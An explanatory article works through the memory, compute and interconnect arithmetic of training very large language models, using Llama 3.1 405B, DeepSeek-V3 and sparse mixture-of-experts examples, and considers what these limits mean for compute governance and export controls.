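# How memory and interconnect limits decide who can train very large AI models, and what that means for governing compute

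## What a training run needs from its hardware

A large AI model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters, and training adjusts them until the model performs its task well. For most of training, a language model's task is to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in an enormous collection of text. No single chip has enough memory or speed to train the largest models, so developers spread the work over thousands of accelerators. These are processors for the matrix arithmetic of AI, such as Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Huawei's Ascend chips. Together the chips have to hold the model and keep exchanging results, so their memory and the links between them matter as well as their speed.

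Compute governance is the use of access to computing hardware, or of knowledge about who has it, to shape who develops AI and how. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) explains that this approach is appealing partly because large training clusters are easy to detect and controlled by few actors. Whether it can work depends on whether a particular actor can train a particular model in useful time with the hardware it has. To find out, an analyst calculates the memory the run needs, splits the work across chips, estimates the communication this split requires, and works out how large the cluster must be. The analyst then asks whether slower links would suffice and who could assemble such a cluster. Regulators need these answers before choosing what to measure, assessing how export controls have worked, or deciding whether to cap the speed of links between chips.

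### The arithmetic

In each training step, the chips run a batch of tokens through the model's layers (the forward pass) and measure the error in its predictions. They then work back through the layers (the backward pass) to compute a gradient for each parameter, which gives the direction and rate at which the error would change if that parameter increased a little. The training algorithm uses the gradients to adjust every parameter slightly, and the next batch runs through the updated model. In ordinary training, the next step therefore can't start until every chip has finished the current one.

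Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, is old by now, but it is a good worked example because Meta published the layout of the run in unusual detail. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, 2024) reports 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens. The batch size began at 4 million tokens and doubled twice, to 16 million, so the run took roughly 1.15 million steps. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, puts the run at 72 days. The run therefore averaged one step every five or six seconds, on up to 16,000 chips.

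The total amount of arithmetic in a run is its training compute. The unit is the FLOP, one operation on decimal numbers, and a simple rule gives a good estimate:

Training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

*All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter in the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model* from Google DeepMind researchers, derives the factor of 6. In the forward pass, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which is 2 FLOP. The backward pass adds 4 more because it needs two calculations of the same size. One finds how the error depends on the parameters, and the other finds how it depends on the layer's inputs, a result the previous layer needs to compute its own gradients. For Llama 3.1 405B, the rule gives 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the same figure that Meta reports.

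Llama 3.1 405B is a dense model, meaning that every token uses every parameter. A mixture-of-experts model is sparse. It contains many sub-networks and sends each token through only a few of them, so only some of its parameters are active for any one token. *ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, counts only active parameters when calculating compute for such models. By that method, training a hypothetical sparse model with 1 trillion parameters, 50 billion of them active per token, on 30 trillion tokens needs 6 × 50 billion × 30 trillion, or 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This model has about two and a half times as many parameters as Llama 3.1 405B but needs less than a quarter of the compute. All 1 trillion parameters must still be held in memory, so comparing the two runs on compute alone would miss the sparse model's greater memory demands.

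The rule leaves out some of the work of attention, the operation that relates each token to the others in its text. This extra work grows with the length of the text. With the proportions that How To Scale Your Model treats as typical, it adds to the rule's estimate a fraction equal to the text length divided by eight times the model's width. For a model as wide as Llama 3.1 405B (16,384), that is about 6% on texts of 8,192 tokens and 100% on texts of 131,072. Meta moved to long texts only near the end of training, for about 800 billion tokens, so the error over the whole run is modest.

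An example from the European Commission also fits the rule. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, the Commission's guidance for AI developers includes an example model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens. The guidance gives its compute as 7.5 × 10²² FLOP, which matches six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens.

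### The chip and its links

An accelerator's usefulness for training depends on its arithmetic speed, its memory and the speed of its links to other chips. How To Scale Your Model's *All About Rooflines* gives the peak speed of the Nvidia H100, which Meta used for the dense example, as about 989 trillion FLOP per second on 16-bit numbers. The chip's high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is packaged beside the processor, holds 80 gigabytes and can deliver about 3.35 terabytes per second. The memory's size determines how much of the model the chip can hold, and its speed determines how quickly the processor can access that data.

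Data in a training run may travel a few millimetres or across an ocean. The shortest trip is between the HBM and the processor, which share a package. The next shortest is within a scale-up domain, a group of accelerators joined by the fastest chip-to-chip links. In Meta's cluster, each domain was a single server with eight GPUs connected by Nvidia's NVLink; newer systems extend the domain to a whole rack. The scale-out network, made up of the data centre's cables and switches, connects the domains to each other. Meta's network connected racks into pods of 3,072 GPUs and eight pods into a cluster within one building, with relatively less capacity between pods than inside them.

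Long-distance fibre connects separate sites. Kryś and colleagues list GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5 among the models that developers trained across several data centres, though nobody outside the companies knows how far apart those were. The last type of link is the public internet, over which start-ups have trained models of around 10 billion parameters on GPUs on different continents. Each step outward generally reduces bandwidth (how much data arrives per second) and adds latency (the delay before any of it arrives).

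When data reaches a chip too slowly, some of the chip's arithmetic speed is wasted. The usual measure of this waste is utilisation, the share of a chip's peak arithmetic speed that goes into training the model. MaxText's *Performance metrics*, the documentation of a training library, notes that chips at 25% utilisation could in theory train four times faster, although no real run reaches 100%. If a piece of work needs 10 milliseconds of arithmetic and 20 milliseconds of data movement, good software does both at once, so the work takes 20 milliseconds and the arithmetic units are idle for half of that time. Engineers call such work communication-bound, and doubling the chip's arithmetic speed would not shorten it because the data movement would still take 20 milliseconds.

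To stay busy, an H100 must do about 300 FLOP for every byte it moves to or from HBM, a figure found by dividing its peak arithmetic speed by its memory speed. Multiplying two large matrices easily exceeds this ratio because each number fetched is used in many multiplications. Doubling the side of two square matrices increases the arithmetic eightfold but the data only fourfold. Small matrices fall short for the same reason. This causes problems for large clusters, because spreading one model over more chips can mean cutting its matrices into smaller pieces and sending more of the traffic over links slower than HBM.

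Meta's run shows a mild form of this effect. Utilisation fell from 43% on 8,192 GPUs to 41% on 16,384 GPUs with the same total batch, because each copy of the model had less work per step. A single slow GPU could also delay thousands of others, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes tools that Meta's engineers built to find slow GPUs.

### Three ways to fall short

Putting the rule together with the hardware gives the length of a run:

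Training time = training compute ÷ (number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation)

*Transformer Math*, a guide from the open research group EleutherAI, gives a shorter form of the same relation, in which the hardware's actual throughput multiplied by time must equal 6 × parameters × tokens. But the formula applies only if the run can start, and it doesn't show why utilisation is low when it is. Discussions of who can train what often fail to distinguish three different barriers.

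A model may not fit in the memory of the available chips. At two bytes each, the parameters of the dense example alone take up 810 gigabytes, more than ten H100s can hold. Training needs several times that for gradients, intermediate results and the optimiser state (the running averages and precise copies that the training algorithm keeps). An actor whose chips can't hold all this can't make up for it by training for longer. It needs more memory or a way to train with less.

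In other cases the model fits and there are plenty of chips, but they spend too much time waiting for each other because of the links between them or the way the developer has split the work. Adding chips may not help much. Google Cloud's *Scale a model on TPUs* notes that each addition cuts the arithmetic time but brings more communication, until communication takes longer than the arithmetic and the gains shrink. Even the best-equipped developers would eventually reach this limit, and anyone with poor links would reach it much sooner. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimated that, with the hardware and methods of the time, efficient three-month runs would stop at about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, some 500 times the dense example. That ceiling is uncertain. Under a more generous assumption about how far batches can grow, the paper's model put it about 100 times higher.

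A cluster may also have enough memory but too few chips to finish training in a reasonable time. A thousand H100s have 80 terabytes of memory, more than enough for the dense example, but at 40% utilisation they would need about three years to train it. Epoch AI says that once a model and its optimiser state fit in memory, there is no fundamental obstacle to training for longer, although engineers have to deal with chips that fail along the way.

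A rule's effect on training depends on which part of the hardware it limits. A limit on memory per chip makes models harder to fit, but a buyer can often compensate by using more chips, which requires more communication between them. A limit on the links between chips makes the chips spend more time idle, waiting for data. A limit on the number of chips makes the run take longer, which stops a developer only if the run would take too long to be worth doing.

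### How long is too long

There is probably a limit to how long a training run is worth making, and it's shorter than one might expect. In *The longest training run*, Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022) consider a developer with a fixed budget and a deadline who must decide when to buy chips and start training. If the developer waits a month, the same money buys better chips, but there is one month less to run them. If performance per dollar grows at a continuous rate *g* per year, a run that starts at time *S* and ends at the deadline *T* delivers compute in proportion to e^(*gS*) × (*T* − *S*). That product is largest when the run lasts 1/*g* years.

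The faster hardware and training methods improve and budgets grow, the shorter the best training run. If only hardware improves, at the assumed growth rate of 0.281, the best length is 3.6 years. Including better training methods reduces it to 1.2 years, and including growing budgets as well reduces it to 6.5 months. In a case added in May 2026, the developer can bring in new chips during the run but must keep its original training method, and the best length is 10.2 months.

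The limit on run length depends most on how fast methods improve, and Epoch AI has since revised its estimate of that rate upwards. It now estimates that methods improve threefold a year and hardware price-performance improves 1.35 times a year. As continuous rates, these are about 1.10 and 0.30. The limit is 1 divided by their sum, which is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months, with an uncertainty range of roughly 6 to 14 months. Frontier runs have lengthened by about 1.4 times a year since 2020, and on that trend they would reach the limit around 2027.

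Developers apparently don't plan this way. *Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, a post from a 2023 mentoring programme between Epoch and Harvard students, checked the model against 95 past runs. The average run used a type of GPU that was two and a half years old, and there was no sign that developers traded run length against better chips. The post also fairly criticises the model's assumptions, since new chips arrive in jumps every year or two and a company that buys chips for one run still has them afterwards. The limit still seems better supported than the theory behind it. The longest run in the data lasted six months, which is within all but the tightest of the model's limits. In a later reply, an Epoch researcher said that developers mostly weigh the gains from further training against the drawbacks of a late release, but that he still expected a limit of about a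 year to hold roughly.

If methods keep improving so that each year the same result takes a third of the compute it took the year before, a rival to the thousand-chip actor, with an identical thousand H100s, could wait two years and start with methods that need a ninth of the compute. The rival would finish in four months, more than eight months ahead of the actor who started at once, without needing better chips. If hardware progress is set to zero in the formula, as for a country entirely cut off from new chips, the best run length rises only from 8.6 months to about 11.

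This assumes that the actor can get the new methods, through published work or its own research, and that progress continues at roughly this pace. An actor with access to neither new chips nor new methods would have no reason to wait, and could sensibly let a run go on for years.

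## Counting the memory a training run needs

The chips in a training run have to hold two kinds of data. The first consists of the parameters (also called weights), their gradients and the optimiser state, and its size grows with the number of parameters. The second is the activations, the intermediate results of the forward pass, which the chips keep until the backward pass has used them. The memory activations need grows with the amount of text the chips process at once. An analyst can estimate the size of both from a few published facts about a model.

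### Sixteen bytes per parameter

Many estimates of training memory still start from the count in *ZeRO* (Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues, 2019), which assumes mixed-precision training with Adam. In mixed precision, the chips do most of the arithmetic on 16-bit numbers (2 bytes each) and keep 32-bit numbers (4 bytes each) where rounding would do harm. Adam is a training algorithm that adjusts each parameter using running averages of its past gradients.

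Each parameter then takes 2 bytes for the weight, 2 for the gradient and 12 for the optimiser state. The 12 bytes are three 32-bit numbers: a precise copy of the weight, a running average of its gradient and a running average of the gradient's square. Training needs the precise copy because each step changes a weight very little. BF16, a common 16-bit format, holds only two or three significant digits, so a change of a tenth of a per cent would be lost to rounding.

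Memory for parameters, gradients and optimiser state = 16 bytes × total parameters

For the dense example this gives 6.48 terabytes (TB), which would fill 81 H100s of 80 gigabytes (GB) each. For the sparse example it gives 16 TB, or 200 H100s.

People often count only the weights, which underestimates the memory needed for training. Rajbhandari and colleagues give the example of GPT-2, which has 1.5 billion parameters. Its weights take 3 GB, but training it needs at least 24 GB. For the dense example, counting only the weights would suggest 11 H100s instead of 81.

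Figures for serving a model to users are misleading for the same reason. Serving needs no gradients or optimiser state, and operators often compress the weights to 8 bits, so six H100s could hold the dense example. Some advertised savings also apply only to serving. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes a design that shrinks the cache a model keeps while reading and writing text to about 2% of a common baseline, for texts of a million tokens. This makes long conversations much cheaper to serve but does not reduce the 16 bytes per parameter that training needs.

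### What newer recipes change

Developers now do much of the arithmetic on 8-bit numbers, in a format called FP8, but this saves much less than half the memory because the precise copies remain. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a run that did most matrix multiplications in FP8 and stored Adam's two running averages in 16 bits, but kept the precise weights and the gradients in 32 bits. This took about 13 bytes per parameter. Meta also added up gradients in 32 bits for Llama 3.1 405B, which would bring an otherwise standard recipe to 18 bytes.

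| Recipe | Working weights | Gradients | Precise weights | Running averages | Total bytes | Dense example | Sparse example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard mixed precision, Adam | 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 6.5 TB | 16 TB |
| Same, with 32-bit gradients | 2 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 18 | 7.3 TB | 18 TB |
| DeepSeek-V3's formats, one 8-bit working copy | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 13 | 5.3 TB | 13 TB |
| Muon for all parameters, 32-bit average | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 12 | 4.9 TB | 12 TB |

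FP8 training seems to preserve model quality if engineers handle it carefully. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) reports an accuracy loss below 0.25% in trials on models of 16 billion and 230 billion parameters. It adds that no earlier open-source large model had used FP8 for training. Others have since adopted it, including the Korean company SK Telecom, whose *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) reports that it sped up training by only about 10%. The *Motif 2 12.7B technical report* (2025) describes an FP8 run on 400 H100s that still kept gradients in 16 bits.

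The last row of the table uses Muon, a training algorithm that keeps one running average per parameter where Adam keeps two. DeepSeek-V4's developers used Muon for most of the model, though their stated reasons were faster learning and stability. Memory was the stated reason for a similar choice in a later model. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), Adam would have added substantially to the optimiser state for the model's new embedding tables, so the developers switched those tables to a method that needs only one average.

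Researchers have compressed the optimiser state much further in small experiments. *MuonQ* (2026) stores Muon's average in 4 bits and reports an average 7.3-fold cut in optimiser memory, with slightly worse predictions. Such a cut may have little effect on peak memory. In *Monarch-Muon* (2026), 8-bit storage made the optimiser's buffers 3.7 times smaller, but peak memory on the single H100 fell by only 2% because activations took up most of the space. Doing the arithmetic and storing the activations in 8 bits cut the peak by 31%.

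For a large run whose recipe is unknown, 16 bytes is still a sensible central estimate, with a range of about 12 to 18. A run that used much less than 12 would need methods that nobody has publicly shown to work at this scale.

### Activations, and calculating them twice

Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues (2022), in *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models*, add up what one layer of a transformer, the standard design for language models, has to keep for the backward pass:

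Activation memory per layer, in bytes = *s* × *b* × *h* × (34 + 5 × *a* × *s* ÷ *h*)

Here *s* is the length of each text in tokens, *b* the number of texts processed together, *h* the model's width and *a* the number of attention heads (parallel units that relate tokens to one another). The 34 covers the inputs and intermediate results of the layer's main operations: 11 for attention, 19 for the block of ordinary matrix multiplications that follows it, and 4 for the steps that rescale numbers between them. The second term comes from the attention matrices, which have an entry for every pair of tokens in every head and so grow with the square of the text's length.

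The dense example has 126 layers, a width of 16,384 and 128 heads. For one text of 8,192 tokens, the first term is about 575 GB across the whole model. The second term is more than nine times as large and brings the total to about 6 TB, nearly as much as the weights, gradients and optimiser state together. The formula describes an older type of layer than Llama's, but the same count for Llama's layers gives a coefficient between 32 and 38 instead of 34, so 575 GB is a fair estimate.

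No large run needs to store every activation, because the chips can discard some and recalculate them when the backward pass reaches them. The attention matrices are the obvious ones to discard, since they take up a lot of memory but need little arithmetic to recalculate. For GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, Korthikanti and colleagues calculated that this selective recomputation saves 70% of activation memory and adds 2.7% more arithmetic. For the dense example it saves 90%, so the 575 GB figure already excludes the attention matrices.

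Full recomputation keeps only the input to each layer, which takes 2 × *s* × *b* × *h* bytes. The dense example then needs 34 GB per text, but the chips have to run the whole forward pass a second time. The forward pass accounts for 2 of the 6 FLOP per parameter and token, so this adds a third to the arithmetic. Even a chip that never waited could then reach only 75% utilisation, because utilisation doesn't count repeated work. Korthikanti and colleagues measured 30–40% more running time with full recomputation. Selective recomputation, together with a better division of activations among the chips, reduced the extra time to 2% on models of 530 billion and 1 trillion parameters.

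Full recomputation can still be the faster choice. SK Telecom's engineers rejected it for A.X K1 after early tests showed that it slowed training by several tens of per cent, but they adopted it for the successor, A.X K2. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that the freed memory let each chip process four texts at a time, and that the larger batches more than made up for the repeated arithmetic. Meta trained on 8,192-token texts without full recomputation, partly by releasing memory once its data was no longer needed.

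Activation memory grows in proportion to the number of texts processed at once. A batch of 16 million tokens contains about 2,000 texts of 8,192 tokens. At 575 GB each, their activations would take up more than a petabyte, or 90% of the memory of 16,384 H100s. The software therefore processes the batch in small portions, adding up the gradients and freeing each portion's activations before starting the next.

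### Dividing the state among chips

In data parallelism, several copies of a model process different texts and then average their gradients. In the simplest version, every chip stores all 16 bytes for every parameter, so adding chips makes the run faster but doesn't allow a larger model to fit. Rajbhandari and colleagues noticed that most of this storage is duplicated and proposed removing the duplication in three stages, a method now known as sharding. PyTorch, a widely used software library, offers a version called fully sharded data parallelism, or FSDP.

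In the table, *P* is the number of parameters and *N* is the number of chips sharing the state. Traffic is the amount of data each chip sends in one training step. Each chip also receives about as much.

| What the chips divide | Bytes per chip | Dense example, 1,024 chips | Traffic per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16*P* | 6,480 GB | 2*P* numbers |
| Stage 1: optimiser state | 4*P* + 12*P*/*N* | 1,625 GB | 2*P* numbers |
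| Stage 2: gradients as well | 2*P* + 14*P*/*N* | 816 GB | 2*P* numbers |
| Stage 3: weights as well | 16*P*/*N* | 6.3 GB | 3*P* numbers |

The first two stages add no communication. Chips average gradients with an all-reduce, an exchange that leaves every chip with the sum of all the chips' values. In the first half of the exchange, each chip receives the summed gradients for its own share of the parameters. In the second half, each chip sends its finished share to all the others. Each half moves about one number per parameter. With stages 1 and 2, the chips update their shares of the weights between the two halves and then send the updated weights instead of the summed gradients, so the volume is the same.

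In stage 3, no chip stores all the weights, so the chips have to collect each layer's weights just before using them, once in the forward pass and again in the backward pass. They still have to add up the gradients. That makes three transfers instead of two, so at 2 bytes per number, the dense example's traffic rises from 1.6 TB to 2.4 TB per chip per step if sharding is the only way the developer divides the model.

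The first two stages can't make a model of this size fit, however many chips are used, because stage 1 leaves 4 bytes per parameter on every chip and stage 2 leaves 2. Developers who use them also have to split the model in other ways. DeepSeek-V3's developers needed only stage 1 because they had already spread the layers and experts over many chips. Meta divided the optimiser state and gradients but kept each layer's weights in place after the forward pass, which used more memory but avoided collecting them again for the backward pass.

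Muon makes sharding harder because it needs a matrix's whole gradient at once, whereas Adam treats every parameter separately, so a matrix can be cut anywhere. DeepSeek-V4's engineers gave whole matrices to individual chips and padded the shares to equal size, which usually added less than 10% to memory. Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, has used Muon on a trillion-parameter model. *Dion3* (2026) attributes this success to a fortunate combination of small matrices, a suitable way of splitting the model, and an older software layout that later versions have dropped. Muon's four-byte saving is therefore easier to get for some models than for others.

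Another option is offloading, or moving data to the ordinary memory attached to a server's main processors. This memory is larger and cheaper than high-bandwidth memory, but the chips reach it over a much slower connection. Rajbhandari and colleagues cite an earlier system that could spend up to half its training time on such transfers. Offloading works better for data that the chips rarely need. For example, DeepSeek-V3's developers used a running average of the weights to check progress. They kept it in ordinary memory and updated it in the background without slowing the run.

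Offloading could let someone start training the dense example on far fewer than 81 H100s, but it would be of little use because the run would take too long. Eleven H100s, which have enough memory to hold the weights alone, would need about 275 years to do the arithmetic at 40% utilisation, even if the transfers took no time.

### Why sparse models need so much memory

In a mixture-of-experts model, different tokens use different sub-networks, or experts, so nearly every expert processes some tokens in a batch of millions. Each expert's weights, gradients and optimiser state must be in memory, so the 16 bytes per parameter apply to total parameters, not only active ones.

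DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any token. In each of its sparse layers, a token goes to 8 of 256 experts, plus one that all tokens share. At 16 bytes per parameter, training it would need 10.7 TB of memory, two-thirds more than the dense example. Counting only the active parameters would give an estimate of 0.6 TB. Its training on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the usual rule, less than a tenth of the dense example's compute.

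Newer models are larger and sparser. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026 with 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a policy paper on export controls. *Joint Effects of GPU Server Topology, Parallelism, and Congestion Control* (2026), a simulation study, reports that the model has 896 experts, of which each token uses 16. The standard recipe would need 45 TB to train a model of this size, which is the memory of 560 H100s. Muon, at 12 bytes per parameter, would need 34 TB.

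### Memory on current chips

The table gives the chipmakers' advertised memory sizes and speeds, which are approximate. The last two columns show how many chips are needed to hold the standard 16 bytes per parameter, leaving no room for activations.

| Chip | Memory | Memory speed | Dense example (6.48 TB) | Sparse example (16 TB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 81 | 200 |
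| Nvidia H200 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s | 46 | 114 |
| Nvidia B200 | 192 GB | 8 TB/s | 34 | 84 |
| Nvidia B300 | 288 GB | 8 TB/s | 23 | 56 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 288 GB | 22 TB/s | 23 | 56 |
| AMD MI300X | 192 GB | 5.3 TB/s | 34 | 84 |
| AMD MI355X | 288 GB | 8 TB/s | 23 | 56 |
| Google TPU, Ironwood | 192 GB | 7.4 TB/s | 34 | 84 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 128 GB | 3.2 TB/s | 51 | 125 |

These counts are too low for real use. Some servers make slightly less memory available than the chip's nominal capacity. Free memory can also be scattered in pieces too small to use, and Rajbhandari and colleagues saw runs fail for lack of space with over 30% of memory still free. Activations also need memory. If each H100 processed one text of 8,192 tokens with full recomputation, activations would take up 34 GB of its 80 GB, and the dense example would need 141 chips instead of 81, not counting temporary working space.

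### The memory floor and the time floor

Even a few hundred chips would be a small cluster by the standards of large AI developers. Two formulas show how far this is from what a run needs in order to finish:

Chips needed to fit = 16 × total parameters ÷ memory per chip

Chips needed to finish = training compute ÷ (peak speed per chip × utilisation × time allowed)

| On H100s at 40% utilisation | Dense example | Sparse example |
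|---|---|---|
| Chips needed to fit | 81 | 200 |
| Training time on that many chips | 37 years | 3.6 years |
| Chips needed to finish in 90 days | 12,300 | 2,900 |

The dense example needs about 150 times as many chips to finish training in 90 days as to fit in memory. For the sparse example the ratio is about 15, because sparsity raises the memory needed and lowers the arithmetic. Time is by far the stricter requirement in both examples, but memory could become the tighter limit for very sparse models with short training runs. The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 but more memory. Using it cuts the number of chips needed to fit the dense example from 81 to 46, but the number needed to finish in 90 days stays at 12,300 unless the extra memory improves utilisation.

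A rule that halved the memory on each chip would likewise raise the minimum for the dense example only from 81 chips to 162, which wouldn't stop anyone who could afford the run. The rule would affect developers more by forcing them to recompute more activations or split the model into smaller pieces.

Even now, the dense model has to be split across chips. The 12,300 H100s together have nearly a petabyte of memory, about 150 times what one copy of the model's weights, gradients and optimiser state requires, but no single chip can hold even a tenth of the weights. Stage 3 sharding solves that problem, but each chip would still process whole texts, so with about 2,000 texts in a batch, some 10,000 chips would be idle. To use them all, the developer has to divide the work on each text among several chips. Meta spread each copy of the model over 128 GPUs, which then had to exchange activations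 throughout every step.

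## Splitting layers across chips, and why this needs the fastest links

Meta divided the 128 GPUs that held each copy of Llama 3.1 405B into 16 groups of eight. Each group held a block of consecutive layers, and its eight GPUs, all in one server, split the work of every layer between them. Engineers call this tensor parallelism. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* explains that it needs more bandwidth and shorter delays than the other ways of dividing the run, so developers usually keep it inside a server. Sparse models also use expert parallelism, which puts different experts on different chips and also creates heavy traffic between them.

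### Cutting the matrices

A transformer layer has an attention block and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. In its simplest form, the feed-forward block multiplies the token's numbers by a widening matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each number and multiplies the result by a narrowing matrix. *Parallelization Strategies for Dense LLM Deployment* (2026) reports that each token in the dense example goes from 16,384 numbers to 53,248 and back. Llama has two widening matrices, but developers can split both the same way.

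Shoeybi, Patwary and colleagues (2019) found a way to divide this work with little communication in *Megatron-LM*. They cut the widening matrix by columns. With eight chips, each chip calculates 6,656 of the 53,248 numbers, and because those numbers are complete, it can apply the nonlinear function to them immediately. They cut the narrowing matrix by rows, so that each chip already holds the inputs its piece needs. Each chip then has a partial result for all 16,384 outputs, and the chips use an all-reduce to add the eight partial results.

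Cutting the widening matrix by rows would leave each chip with only partial results, so the chips would need an extra all-reduce to add them before applying the nonlinear function. Suppose the function replaces negative numbers with zero, and two chips hold partial results of 3 and −2. The correct answer is 1, but if each chip applies the function before they add their results, they get 3.

Attention is easier to divide because its heads work independently. The dense example has 128 heads, so each of eight chips handles 16. The rows of the matrix that combines the heads are also divided among the chips, which requires a second all-reduce. In the backward pass, each chip computes only its own contribution to the gradient of a block's input, so the chips must sum their contributions with an all-reduce, once for the feed-forward block and once for attention. That makes four all-reduces per layer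 for a forward and backward pass. Full recomputation adds two more, so *RPEG* (2026) counts six.

Shoeybi and colleagues used eight-way splitting to train a model of 8.3 billion parameters on 512 GPUs. Each GPU ran at 76% of the speed they measured on a single GPU with a smaller model. Models have since grown much larger, but *Tensor-Parallelism with Partially Synchronized Activations* (2025) reports that developers still typically split even the largest language models only eight ways. The paper proposes a model design in which the chips add up only part of each result, which reduces the traffic but requires changing the model.

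### What an all-reduce costs

In a ring all-reduce, *n* chips form a circle and divide the data into *n* pieces. At each step, every chip passes one piece to its neighbour, which adds its own values. After *n* − 1 steps, each chip holds the complete sum for one piece. The chips then take another *n* − 1 steps to pass the finished pieces around the circle. Each step moves 1/*n* of the data, so:

Data sent per chip = 2 × (*n* − 1) ÷ *n* × size of the data

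For eight chips, this is 1.75 times the size of the data, and it approaches twice the size for large groups. *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) shows that chips can't reduce this by rearranging their messages. At least *n* − 1 messages must pass before any chip can have the complete sum, and the other *n* − 1 chips must then each receive it. However, network switches that do the adding themselves can roughly halve the traffic.

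An all-reduce takes a time equal to this amount of data divided by the link speed, plus a short startup delay. *KernelSight-LM* (2026), which describes a simulator of models in use, reports that this formula closely fits measured times on both NVLink and the slower connections inside ordinary servers.

### The dense example on three kinds of link

For one text of 8,192 tokens, each all-reduce in the dense example adds up 8,192 × 16,384 numbers. At 2 bytes each, these take up 268 MB, so each of the eight chips sends 470 MB. The model has 126 layers and needs four all-reduces per layer, for a total of 504. Each chip therefore sends about 237 GB and receives the same amount.

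The arithmetic for the same text is 6 × 405 billion × 8,192, or 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Meta's GPUs each achieved about 400 trillion FLOP per second, so eight would take 6.2 seconds. Eight H100s can't hold the whole model, but this doesn't affect the comparison, because each GPU in Meta's layout handled a sixteenth of the layers and so a sixteenth of both the arithmetic and the traffic.

| Link | One-way speed | Time to send 237 GB |
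|---|---|---|
| NVLink on an H100 | 450 GB/s | 0.5 seconds |
| Network port, 400 Gbit/s | 50 GB/s | 4.7 seconds |
| Internet connection, 1 Gbit/s | 0.125 GB/s | 32 minutes |

Chips can do little other work during these transfers, because the next operation usually needs the sum. Meta's 6.2 seconds already includes any waiting for NVLink. If the same GPUs had to use their network ports instead, the extra 4.2 seconds would make the run about two-thirds longer and cut utilisation from about 41% to 24%. Training would be expensive but still possible. At 1 Gbit/s, the transfers would take about 300 times as long as the arithmetic, and tensor parallelism would be useless.

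The startup delays hardly matter here. Epoch AI uses 9 microseconds as a reasonable delay for one exchange, which adds up to less than 5 milliseconds over all 504. Exchange time depends mainly on bandwidth, so exchanges take longer on chips with deliberately slowed links, such as those Nvidia made to comply with US export rules, in proportion to the slowdown.

In servers without NVLink, GPUs communicate through the main processor at 32–64 GB/s. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) estimates that eight-way tensor parallelism becomes 10 to 30 times slower on such servers and advises against splitting a layer over more than two GPUs. The advice is sound, but the estimate holds only for the data transfers. For a model as wide as the dense example, the whole run would slow down much less, because arithmetic takes much of the time.

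### Sending tokens to experts

In expert parallelism, each chip holds a few whole experts. When a batch reaches a sparse layer, a small component called the router chooses experts for each token. Each chip sends its tokens' data to the chips that hold the chosen experts (dispatch). Those chips run the experts on the data and send the results back (combine). Both transfers are all-to-all exchanges, in which every chip may send different data to every other chip.

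*Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core*, a 2026 technical report from Nvidia, gives a formula for the traffic. The report's formula, written for a single token and exchange, is:

Numbers sent per token = experts per token × model width × (*n* − 1) ÷ *n*

Here *n* is the number of chips the experts are spread across. The last factor accounts for tokens that are already on the same chip as their expert. The total number of experts doesn't appear in the formula, so adding experts doesn't add traffic as long as each token still uses the same number of them.

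*Mixture-of-Kittens* (Sul, Brown and colleagues, 2026) lists the dimensions of several current models. In Kimi K2.7 Code, each token is a vector of 7,168 numbers and goes to 8 of 384 experts. If 64 chips share the experts and send 16-bit numbers, each exchange moves 113 KB per token. A layer needs four exchanges, a dispatch and a combine in both the forward and backward passes, for a total of about 450 KB per token.

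The experts' arithmetic for that token, including one expert that all tokens share, is about 2.4 billion FLOP per layer. An H100 at 40% utilisation would do it in 6 microseconds. NVLink could send the 450 KB in 1 microsecond. But if the 64 chips are in eight servers, seven-eighths of the traffic has to cross the network, which takes 8 microseconds at 50 GB/s, longer than the arithmetic.

Nvidia measured a similar gap. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* reports that, for DeepSeek-V3 with 64-way expert parallelism, the exchanges took around 20% of training time inside a 72-GPU rack before any optimisation, compared with 40–60% on H100 servers. Nvidia's engineers also timed the dispatch step with improved software. Going from 8 to 64 GPUs raised the time from 0.39 to 0.68 milliseconds in the rack, but from 0.66 to 4.6 milliseconds on H100 servers, where the larger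 group had to use the network.

When several of a token's experts are in the same server, developers can reduce traffic between servers by sending one copy of the token there and passing it on over NVLink. Nvidia's engineers used this method, among others, to halve the 64-way dispatch time on H100s from 9.2 milliseconds. Developers can reduce traffic further by restricting the router. DeepSeek limited each token in DeepSeek-V3 to experts on at most four servers, so no token crossed the network more than four times in a dispatch, even though it used eight routed experts. The restriction gives the router less freedom to choose the best experts.

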